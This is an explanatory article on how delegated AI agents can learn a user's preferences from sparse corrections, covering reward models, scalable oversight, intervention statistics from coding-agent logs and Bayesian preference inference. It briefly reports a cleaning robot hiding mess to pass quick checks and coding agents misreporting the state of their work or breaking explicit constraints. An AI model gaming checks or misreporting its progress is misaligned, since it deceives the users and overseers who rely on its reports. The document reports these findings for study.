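# Steering AI agents with sparse user feedback

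## Delegated agents and the shortage of feedback

A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps for a user who does not direct each step. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text) and tools that let it run code, search websites, fill in forms or send messages. A programmer might give an agent a bug report and come back to a finished fix, or an office worker might ask one to arrange a trip. In both cases the agent makes dozens or hundreds of choices that the user did not specify, and the user looks at only a few of them, or only at the result.

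So the user gives the agent little guidance: an initial request, often a line or two long, and then an occasional complaint, edit or approval. Sparse feedback means explicit signals from the user that cover only a small share of the agent's decisions. Much of what follows concerns one kind of signal, the correction. A correction is a statement or act by which the user shows that the agent should have done something differently, such as complaining about a paragraph the agent drafted or rewriting it.

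Steerability is how reliably a user's signal changes the agent's later behaviour as intended, without changing anything else. An agent is hard to steer if it ignores a remark, or if it changes five habits in response to a remark about one.

### A traveller and forty bookings

Suppose an agent books forty flights in a year for one traveller, who gives it a destination and a date for each. She corrects it twice. In March it books a 6:10 a.m. departure, and she replies "not this early". In September it books a one-stop flight for €240, and she cancels it and buys the direct flight for €310 herself, without explanation. She takes the other thirty-eight flights as booked.

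The traveller corrected two of the agent's forty bookings, or 5%. Each booking involved eight choices: departure time, airline, airport, number of stops, fare type, seat, baggage, and how long to wait for a better price. The agent therefore made 320 choices, and the traveller objected to two of them, or 0.6%. The agent has to base its other assumptions about her on something besides her corrections.

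An agent's capability doesn't determine whether feedback changes what it does later. An agent may be able to search every airline, hold fares and rebook within seconds of a cancellation, and still book an early flight in April after the user has said "not this early." *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly separates autonomy from capability, arguing that how independently an agent works can be a deliberate design decision.

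Steerability also differs from obedience to one prompt. If the traveller writes "move this to nine o'clock" and the agent does so, it has obeyed. But if it picks another 6:10 departure a month later, the correction had no lasting effect. If it never again books anything before noon, or begins to choose more expensive airlines, the correction had too broad an effect. The evidence for steerability is therefore in the later bookings, including those the correction should not have changed.

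### Reward functions and the average user

Researchers in machine learning usually represent what somebody wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, here for one user. For the traveller it might look like this:

R(flight) = −price − *a* × (number of stops) − *b* × (hours before 8:00)

where *a* and *b* are the sums in euros that she would pay to avoid a stop, or to avoid leaving an hour earlier. With the right *a* and *b* in hand, booking becomes a search problem. She has never written them down, though, and if someone asked her for them she would probably have to guess.

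In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that reward functions are hard to design partly because users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. They proposed learning the function from interaction with the user. The learned estimate, called a reward model, then provides the scores for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that shifts a system towards whatever behaviour scores higher.

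Developers of language models use a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such picks to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B), and equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The raters are typically a large pool of people that rarely includes the eventual user.

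Suppose 100 raters compare a cheap one-stop flight with a more expensive direct one, and 70 prefer the cheap one. A reward model trained on their pooled choices will score the cheap flight about 0.85 higher, because that gap reproduces the 70% split. An agent that picks the highest score will then book the one-stop flight every time, for everyone, including our traveller, who prefers the direct one. Hiring ten thousand more raters would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which flight she prefers.

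The average still gives the agent a sensible prior, which is its estimate of a user's preferences before that user has given any signal. Hardly anyone wants a fourteen-hour layover, so the agent can avoid one without waiting for a complaint. Where preferences differ between users, the agent needs a signal from the user herself.

### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes the shortage of feedback as a problem of scalable oversight. In its example, designers want an office-cleaning robot to maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result in detail. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These checks follow the real objective only loosely, since a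 robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on both but would fail the detailed inspection.

They gave the problem a precise form, which they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent acts over many episodes and sees its reward on only a small fraction of them, yet its performance counts on all of them. If the episodes are the traveller's bookings, r₁ to r₄₀, the agent should make the whole sum r₁ + … + r₄₀ as large as possible while observing only a couple of its terms. (Even this flatters her agent. She supplied a complaint and a cancelled ticket, and neither is a number.)

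An agent could discard the unlabelled episodes and learn only from the labelled ones, but Amodei and colleagues expected this to be very slow. They hoped instead that it could learn which easy-to-make observations predict the real reward, and under what conditions. The robot might discover that asking "is the room clean?" closely approximates the long inspection, and later that looking for visible dirt approximates the answer to that question. It would then need only a few real inspections. They also thought this approach might encourage honesty. Where a sparse check is reliable, an agent benefits from keeping the user's everyday reactions informative, because those reactions help it predict the result of the check.

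Their paper considers two ways of choosing the episodes in which the agent sees its reward. The episodes may be chosen at random, and the authors suggested a simple experiment that shows the reward on a random 10% of episodes in basic control tasks. Alternatively, the agent may request the reward where it would learn most. A user's corrections fit neither arrangement, because the user decides when to give them. The traveller speaks up when something annoys her enough, so her two corrections are not a random sample of her opinions about the forty flights.

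The term has since broadened. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists two practical difficulties behind scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. Much theoretical work now focuses on complexity. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the standard assumption is that a function encodes our true preferences, and that this function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. The difficulty with booking flights is frequency. The traveller can judge an itinerary in ten seconds, but she won't do it 320 times a year, because there would then be little point in delegating the booking.

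Her case is closer to the definition in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which refers to supervising models with limited resources and bandwidth. The same paper notes that people make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, so even the few signals an agent receives may be wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research in its field has concentrated on how to certify an AI's answers and has neglected how a model learns the right function at all. This criticism applies fairly well to the traveller's case, where most of the difficulty is in learning the function from only two corrections a year.

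### How often users step in

The traveller is invented, but programmers leave records. Coding agents log their sessions, and three studies from 2026 have counted how often people intervene.

The largest study is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and a coding agent, Claude Code. It analysed millions of interactions with them and found that as users gain experience, they give Claude Code more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval, so that it need not ask permission for each action, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure exceeds 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt on 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent between user messages), and more experienced users on about 9%.

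Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Newcomers approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the company also lists other explanations: experienced users may bring harder tasks, and the product's default settings push newcomers towards step-by-step approval. Whatever the reason, experienced users let about nine in ten turns run to the end.

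Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 5% the requirements had changed. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction on about 3% of turns.

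*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions that software developers recorded with a logging tool from the company Entire.io and published along with their code. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories (project archives), with over 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls (single actions in which an agent reads a file, edits it or runs a command). In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to the rate that Anthropic gives for beginners, and pushed back after the agent had finished on 45.7%. Together, interruptions and pushback occurred in about half of all turns.

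The figure of one half, which would hardly count as sparse feedback, is uncertain because it depends partly on a language model's labels. A model read each prompt that was not an interruption and labelled it a correction, a rejection, a failure report or ordinary progress. Two human annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. The model that labelled the full dataset matched a set of 100 human labels 79% of the time on that yes-or-no question and 67% on the four-way one. The true rate could be noticeably higher or lower than half. The pushback label also includes messages like "it's still crashing", which report that the code is broken but contain almost no information about what this particular user prefers.

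People also correct agents through their actions, and an agent that attends only to messages misses this feedback. In these sessions, people deleted about 30% of the code that agents produced before it reached the finished project.

Anthropic's findings differ from those of Baumann and colleagues on how often coding agents ask users for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company adds that the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. In *SWE-chat*, the agent asks on only about 3% of turns, while users interrupt on 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent writes. Baumann and colleagues note the discrepancy but don't explain it. Part of it may come from how questions are counted. Their example of a clarification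 is a call to Claude Code's dedicated question tool, and if they count only those calls, they miss questions the agent writes as ordinary text. The two studies also cover different users. Applying both methods to the same sessions would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Why developers push back

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated the reasons in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, supplied 14,789 of the sessions. The other 5,785 came from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not independent. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed every episode that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896 candidates. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of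 200 to be genuine.

Tang and colleagues find 0.132 breakdown episodes per user turn when the agent works inside a code editor and 0.051 when it works from the command line. *SWE-chat* reports 45.7%, about nine times the command-line rate, even though over two thirds of the command-line sessions come from *SWE-chat* itself. Method probably accounts for most of the gap. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown once, however many messages the developer spends on it, and exclude it when the evidence is thin, whereas Baumann and colleagues label every prompt in *SWE-chat*. Any "correction rate" for coding agents therefore depends on how corrections are defined.

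The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported the state of its own work in 23%, and written faulty code in 18%. These reasons can overlap. Of the misreadings, 44% stemmed from a request that left out an important detail. One developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination, but the agent built infinite scroll, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

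The developer who asked for a minimal change to one database column and got a full migration workflow had already stated the constraint, so more feedback of the same kind would not obviously have helped. A fair share of the friction in these logs therefore comes from agents failing to use what users told them, and only some of it from users telling them too little. These proportions may be skewed, because users tend to protest when an agent breaks an explicit rule but tend to fix small coding errors themselves, and those fixes don't appear in a chat log if users don't mention them.

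Only 9% of episodes were visibly resolved in the logs, and in 91% of those, the developer had to push back first.

The developers in *SWE-chat* are also unusual, because they use new open-source tools and agree to publish their conversations. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and the dataset contains no code from private companies. When a developer abandons a session without committing anything, the log is lost, so some of the strongest disapproval is missing from the record. The most common type of user is what Baumann and colleagues call the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and corrects the details of how the agent pursues it. Developers can also check software easily by running it. People who delegate their travel or correspondence probably correct agents less often.

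There is less evidence from outside programming. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside institutions analysed roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and that friction was common and often useful, because seeing a first attempt pushed people to clarify what they meant. Most of these findings are similar to those from the coding logs. But a conversation that the user steers throughout is quite different from a delegated task, and Anthropic's summary gives no per-turn correction rate to compare with the others.

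### Rare per action, common per session

Whether corrections are rare depends on whether one counts turns or sessions. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt 9% of turns. If turns were independent, about 85% of 20-turn sessions would contain at least one interruption (1 − 0.91^20). For sessions of five turns, the median length that Tang and colleagues report for Claude Code, about 38% would.

Assuming that interruptions are independent across turns probably overstates how many sessions contain one. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with some misalignment, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing more, against 34% after a session without any. If misalignment also clusters within sessions, the same average rate of interruptions is concentrated in fewer sessions. In an extreme case where half of all 20-turn sessions have interruptions on 18% of turns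 and the other half have none, the average is still 9%, but only 49% of sessions contain an interruption.

Counting by action gives a very different picture. *SWE-chat* has nearly nine tool calls for every user prompt. At an interruption on 4.5% of turns, that comes to one interruption for every 190 or so actions. Even with every kind of pushback included, there is about one signal for every 17 actions, and a single message may concern one of those actions, or several, or the general direction of the work. (The interruption and pushback rates come from Claude Code alone and the tool calls from all the agents in the collection, so these are rough figures.)

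The same pattern holds for the traveller's year. With a 5% chance of correction per booking, her agent has about an 87% chance of receiving at least one complaint over forty bookings. But at her actual rate, the chance that it receives feedback on any particular decision is 1 in 160.

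## What a single correction reveals

The traveller's agent receives two corrections a year, so it needs to learn as much as it can from each. In September she cancelled a one-stop flight at €240 and bought the direct one for €310, which suggests that avoiding the stop was worth more than €70 to her. Her message in March, "not this early", is less precise. The agent learns that 6:10 was too early, but not whether 7:00 would have been fine or how much she would pay to leave later.

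Other kinds of feedback also leave out information. An instruction such as "nothing before eight" covers many bookings, but she gives it before she has seen the flights it will exclude. If the agent shows her two flights and she picks one, it learns little beyond her preference between those two. A low rating shows that she is unhappy with a booking, but not what she wanted. An interruption may have nothing to do with her preferences, since people also stop an agent because it is slow.

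### Feedback as a choice between options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single way to interpret all these signals. The agent can treat whatever a user does as a choice among the things she could have done, and infer that she preferred its outcome to the alternatives. The agent needs to know what the options were. It also needs a rule, called a grounding, that links each option to an outcome, because a reward function can score a flight but not a sentence or a button press.

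Their examples mostly involve robots. Applied to the traveller, the scheme looks like this:

| Signal | Example | What she chose between | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Nothing before eight" | The instructions she might have given | Flights that fit her words are better on average than flights that fit the alternatives |
| Comparison | She picks one of two flights | The two flights | The one she picked is better |
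| Edit | She replaces the booked flight | The booked flight and the replacement | The replacement is better |
| Spoken correction | "Not this early" | The changes she might have asked for | A similar flight at a later hour is better |
| Rating | Thumbs down | Thumbs up or thumbs down | The flight is worse than she expected |
| Interruption | She halts a booking midway | Stopping the agent or letting it finish | No booking is better than this one |

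The entry for ratings is based on experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner for doing better or worse than they expected. So a thumbs-down on a decent flight may mean only that the user expected a better one.

The options she passed over also help the agent interpret her words. "Not this early" is literally consistent with booking no flight at all, but if she had wanted to stay at home, she would have said so. She also chooses how to give feedback. In September she cancelled and rebooked instead of sending a message, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from such choices too.

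The agent often has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference. Suppose it assumes that she compared her €310 direct flight with every flight that day, including a direct one at €280 an hour later. It will conclude that leaving an hour earlier was worth at least €30 to her. If the airline's website never showed her the cheaper flight, she made no such choice. (Accepting a booking can also count as a choice, but only if she looked at it.)

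Jeon and colleagues assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. Let u(c) be the utility of option c, meaning the value to the user of the outcome it leads to. She picks c with probability

P(c) = exp(β × u(c)) / Σ exp(β × u(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ open to her. The number β (beta) measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that reward models use for raters' picks between two answers.

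Psychologists and economists widely use the same model. Jeon and colleagues also derive it as the model that requires the fewest further assumptions when we know only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best.

The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the user's preference from the choice. It starts with a prior probability for each reward function the user might have. It multiplies each prior by the probability that a user with that reward function would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The rescaled values, called the posterior, are the probabilities the agent should assign to the reward functions after seeing the choice.

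### An $80 swap

Suppose the agent books a 6 a.m. flight, and the traveller swaps it for a later one that costs $80 more. The agent assumes that avoiding the early start is worth $0, $50 or $150 to her, with each equally likely at first, and that β is 0.05 per dollar. If avoiding the early start is worth *v* dollars, the later flight is better for her by *v* − 80 dollars, and she makes the swap with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05 × (*v* − 80))).

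| Value of avoiding the early start | Prior | Probability of the swap | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| $50 | 0.33 | 0.182 | 0.16 |
| $150 | 0.33 | 0.971 | 0.83 |

(The posteriors add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

Before the swap, the agent's average estimate of what she would pay to avoid the early start was $67, which is less than $80, so booking the early flight was sensible. Afterwards the average is $132, so the agent should book the later flight if the same two come up again.

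Much of the information comes from the price she paid. If the two flights had cost the same, the posterior would have been 0.21, 0.38 and 0.41. The agent would have learned that she probably minds early starts, but very little about how much she minds them.

The result also depends on β, which the agent has to assume or estimate. If β is 0.05 per dollar, a traveller choosing between two flights picks the worse one 8% of the time when it is worse by $50. If β is 0.01, she does so 38% of the time, and the posterior probability of $150 is only 0.48. Whatever she chooses, the agent's estimate can't exceed $150, because that is the highest value it considers.

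### When she had another reason

The traveller may have swapped flights to avoid the airline. Suppose the two flights were with different airlines, and there was an even chance beforehand that she would pay $150 to avoid the early flight's airline. Disliking that airline would explain the swap about as well as disliking the hour. The probability that avoiding the early start is worth $150 to her then falls from 0.83 to 0.48, and the probability that it is worth nothing rises from 0.02 to 0.24. If only one traveller in ten disliked the airline that much, the probability that avoiding the early start is worth $150 would be 0.72. Seeing her make the same swap between the same two airlines would do little to show which explanation is right, but seeing her choose between an early and a late flight on one airline would. Even then, the agent wouldn't know whether she minds early starts on every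 trip or only on some.

She may also have made a mistake. The exponential model allows for mistakes but assumes that bigger ones are rarer, whereas tapping the wrong row on a phone is equally likely however bad the mistake is. If 10% of her choices are slips that land on either flight at random, the posterior for $150 drops only to 0.77. A consistent mistake does more damage. Suppose she forgets every time that the later flight lands after the last train, and has to pay for a taxi. The model treats each swap as independent evidence, so a second one raises the posterior for $150 to 0.97, even though the same oversight caused both.

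The user may also have swapped flights for a reason the agent cannot represent, such as a colleague being on the later flight. An agent that describes flights only by price, time, airline and stops will still attribute the swap to one of those, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the agent started with.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In their example, a person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the objectives the robot considers includes distance from the table. They argue that the robot should estimate both which hypothesis is most likely and whether any of them is correct, which it can do by inferring β along with the person's preferences.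 If every hypothesis explains her behaviour badly, the estimate of β falls, because her actions look close to random under all of them. The robot can then be more cautious about what it learns from her actions.

The same approach works for the traveller if she acts on her hidden reason more than once. Suppose that in March she pays $80 extra to move from a 6 a.m. flight to a later one, and in May pays $80 extra to move from a later flight to one at 6 a.m., both times to travel with the colleague. With β fixed at 0.05, the agent's posterior is 0.53 for $0, 0.45 for $50 and 0.02 for $150, which gives no sign that all three hypotheses fit her choices poorly. Even the best of them gives this pair of choices a probability of only 0.0003, whereas someone choosing at random would produce it a quarter of the time. An agent that also estimates β can detect this poor fit.

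Sparse feedback makes this much harder. After March, the $150 hypothesis explains everything the agent has seen, and nothing looks wrong until May. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, particularly when it has a rich set of hypotheses. They expect the robot would need much more human input to tell the difference.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

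All of these inferences assume that the traveller's choices broadly serve her preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that no amount of observation can establish this. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns R into behaviour π and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π, and any pair for which *p*(R) = π explains it perfectly. Such a pair exists for every possible reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

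At least three explanations therefore fit the traveller's forty bookings. She may dislike early flights and choose sensibly. She may have no preferences and book in this pattern out of habit. Or she may love early flights and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. More data wouldn't help, since all three explanations would still fit even if the agent knew exactly what she would do in every situation.

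Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do when several theories fit equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation (its Kolmogorov complexity). The explanation from habit is about as short as any can be, because it contains little more than a description of her behaviour. The perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. The sensible explanation is probably long, because it has to specify the strength of all her biases. They prove the first two claims, given a reasonable programming language, and offer the third as a conjecture.

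The exponential model has a simpler form of the same problem. Its probabilities depend only on the product β × u, so changing the sign of both β and u makes no difference. The agent in the $80 example avoids this because its designer decided in advance that β is positive and that the traveller would rather pay less. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions and connect the need for them to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

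Economists who infer preferences from purchases often assume that buyers are rational. The exponential model makes a weaker assumption, that people are rational apart from random noise. Other researchers model a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer it together with the person's preferences. The agent could also ask the traveller which of her choices were mistakes, but it would still need assumptions, because people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

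For most bookings the assumptions are harmless. Nobody seriously suspects that the traveller loves the 6 a.m. flights she pays $80 to avoid. The assumptions start to matter when her choices conflict. Suppose she books late flights, then complains on the day because she gets home at midnight. Either the booking or the complaint could be the mistake, and we can't tell which from her record alone. Two of her friends might well agree on which it was. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can make such judgements because they share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

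### Instructions as evidence

The traveller may not be able to avoid all this even by telling the agent exactly what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a complete, written-out reward function is only evidence about what its author wants. People write objectives with particular situations in mind, and an objective that works in those situations may fail in others.

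In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function leaves out lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward function literally, it has no reason to go around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the exponential model to the act of writing the objective:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

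Here V measures how well the resulting behaviour would meet the true objective in the environment the engineer had in mind. That environment contained no lava, so she was equally likely to write this reward function whether or not she minded lava. The omission of lava is therefore no evidence that it is safe, and the robot should keep its prior belief about it.

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to "always book the cheapest" while thinking of short daytime flights. On those routes, the instruction leads to the same bookings whether or not she would mind a night in an airport. The first time the cheapest fare includes an overnight layover, the agent should recognise that her instruction wasn't about layovers and assume she doesn't want one, since hardly anyone does.

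Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The engineer's environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test environment was 5% lava. Their robot considered many reward functions that fitted the stated one and planned for the worst case among them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally, even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted terrain into the three types the engineer had expected. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot had to make a harder inference, explaining behaviour planned on the classified terrain and working out how uncertain that explanation was.

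But a robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its user would love, so the traveller's agent might never try a new direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. Their method, which they tested only with simulated engineers, also fails if neither the true objective nor something close to it is among the hypotheses, a problem that Bobu and colleagues later tried to detect.

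*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to several instructions. The designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot combines them, treating each as evidence of what the designer wants in that environment. The traveller might ask for the cheapest flight on weekend trips and the fastest one to client meetings. An agent using this method would look for preferences that explain both instructions, whereas a literal agent would have to decide which one overrides the other.

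### Do language models learn from choices?

An agent built on a language model doesn't normally carry out any of these calculations. It reads the conversation so far and generates a response, so researchers have to test whether its behaviour changes as Bayes' rule requires. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with flights.

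In each of five rounds, the model received three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommended one, and was then told which the user preferred. The 624 users were simple programs that always chose the flight with the highest reward. Each had a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model's recommendations on 100 new sets of three flights. For comparison, they built a "Bayesian Assistant", a program that starts by treating every possible user as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule exactly. People also did the assistant's task with 48 of the users.

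| Who recommended the flight | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

A single choice among three flights raised the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy from chance to 58%, and the next four choices together added 23 percentage points. Llama 3 70B, the best of the language models, needed all five rounds to reach the accuracy the Bayesian Assistant had after one. Gemma 2 9B didn't improve. Neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor extending the interaction to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest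 option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on example conversations. In one version, called oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. All three models did better after Bayesian teaching. Gemma 2 9B reached 61% after oracle teaching and 76% after Bayesian teaching. The figures were 62% and 75% for Llama 3 8B, and 53% and 68% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

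Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from the right answers, even when the guesses are wrong. In the first round nobody could know what the user wants, so the right answer doesn't follow from anything the model has seen. The Bayesian Assistant's guess does follow from the evidence, and Qiu and colleagues had expected that imitating it would teach a model to stay uncertain and update. Gemma also became more sensitive to how informative a set of flights was, especially after Bayesian teaching. This would help the traveller's agent, since a choice between flights that differ only in departure time shows more clearly whether she cares when she leaves.

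The training also carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, Gemma scored 37% without training, 53% after oracle teaching and 66% after Bayesian teaching. In a shopping task with real products, it scored 54%, 61% and 73%.

Qiu and colleagues asked 500 real users to state their preferences and then choose flights. The participants' choices didn't always match what they had said, and all the assistants did worse with them than with the simulated users. The untrained models did well from the start, apparently because most people prefer cheaper flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. The models with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. Its exact calculation is optimal only if users behave as it assumes, which these participants didn't do.

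None of the models in these tests is recent. Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would also benefit from Bayesian teaching, so the untrained models' low scores may not hold for today's agents. The task was also much easier than the traveller's case in one respect, because the model learned the user's favourite after every round.

A model could give Bayesian answers without doing anything like Bayesian reasoning internally. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the Gemma models from this study. The version trained with Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian Assistant on 84% of recommendations, and the one trained with oracle teaching agreed on 69%. In both, the researchers could read an estimate of the user's preferences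 from the model's internal activity, mostly in its middle layers.

They then altered that activity to implant a different belief about the user, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-taught model passed this check 77% of the time, and the oracle-taught model passed 52% of the time, which is close to chance. This suggests that the oracle-taught model holds information about the user that it largely fails to use.

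In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best recommendation directly from the beliefs they had read from each model. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-taught model and 9 for the oracle-taught one. The small gain for the Bayesian-taught model also suggests that most of its remaining errors come from its beliefs about the user, though some may come from imperfect readings of those beliefs.

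## How few signals can be enough

Suppose every traveller has one of 1,000 preference profiles, all equally likely, and the agent can ask yes-or-no questions to find out which profile is hers. A question helps most when half of the remaining profiles predict a yes and half predict a no, because either answer then rules out half of them. Ten such questions are enough, since 2^10 = 1,024. The exact figure is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. (A bit is the information in a reliable answer to a question that could equally well have gone either way.)

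People make mistakes, though. If each answer is wrong one time in ten, the agent can't rule out any profile for certain, and the errors use up part of each answer:

H(0.1) = −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

Each answer then provides 0.53 bits, and 9.97 / 0.53 is 18.8, so the agent needs about 19 answers.

Even with 19 answers, the best possible questions would identify the right profile at most 77% of the time. There are 2^19 possible sequences of 19 answers, or about 524 for each profile. That is enough to cover every way of getting up to two answers wrong, but only a third of the ways of getting three wrong. By the same reasoning, identifying the right profile 95% of the time takes at least 27 answers.

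The traveller gives two corrections a year. If they were ideal answers, the agent would know her profile after five years. If one in ten were wrong, it would need more than nine. Her real corrections probably give it less information, because she complains when something annoys her, and what annoys her often annoys most people. If 90% of the profiles dislike a 6:10 departure, hearing that she does too gives the agent only 0.15 bits. A second complaint about an early flight adds less than the first. As with the swapped flight, the agent also may not know which feature of the booking she objected to.

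A correction in words can carry more than one bit, since the user picks it from everything she might have said. "Nothing before eight unless it saves €100" would settle several yes-or-no questions at once. Rules in words may also be easier to learn from. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues, 2024) found that a small language model picked up people's writing styles better from written rules than from examples of their writing. But another model had extracted those rules from large collections of writing, in one case 1,500 product reviews per person, so the result doesn't show that a handful of rules is enough.

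### Asking better questions

An agent can learn more from each answer by choosing what to ask. In the earlier example of the $80 swap, the agent thought that avoiding an early start was worth $0, $50 or $150 to the traveller, with each equally likely. Suppose it offers her an early flight and a later one, and can choose the price difference. With the same exponential choice model (β = 0.05 per dollar), her choice provides this much information on average:

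| Extra cost of the later flight | Chance she picks it | Information from her choice |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 81% | 0.24 bits |
| $25 | 67% | 0.40 bits |
| $55 | 50% | 0.54 bits |
| $95 | 35% | 0.65 bits |
| $150 | 17% | 0.30 bits |
| $300 | Almost 0% | Almost none |

A good question has an answer that the agent is unsure of but the user finds easy to give. Suppose the agent asks a traveller to choose between a cheaper flight and a later one that lets her sleep longer. If the price difference is $300, the agent can already predict her answer. If it is $55, the agent can't predict which flight she will pick, yet the question is worse than one with a $95 difference. A traveller who would pay $50 to sleep longer hardly cares which flight she gets when the difference is $55, so her choice is close to random.

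*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method of this kind for autonomous driving. The method treats each possible reward function as a point in a space. It shows a person two ways of driving, and her choice lowers the weight of every point that fits it badly. The method looks for the pair for which her choice will remove the most volume from the space. If the traveller's reward function had only the two unknowns *a* and *b* from the earlier formula, the space would be a plane. Asking her to choose between a direct flight at €310 and a one-stop flight at €240, both leaving at the same hour, would divide that plane along the line *a* = 70.

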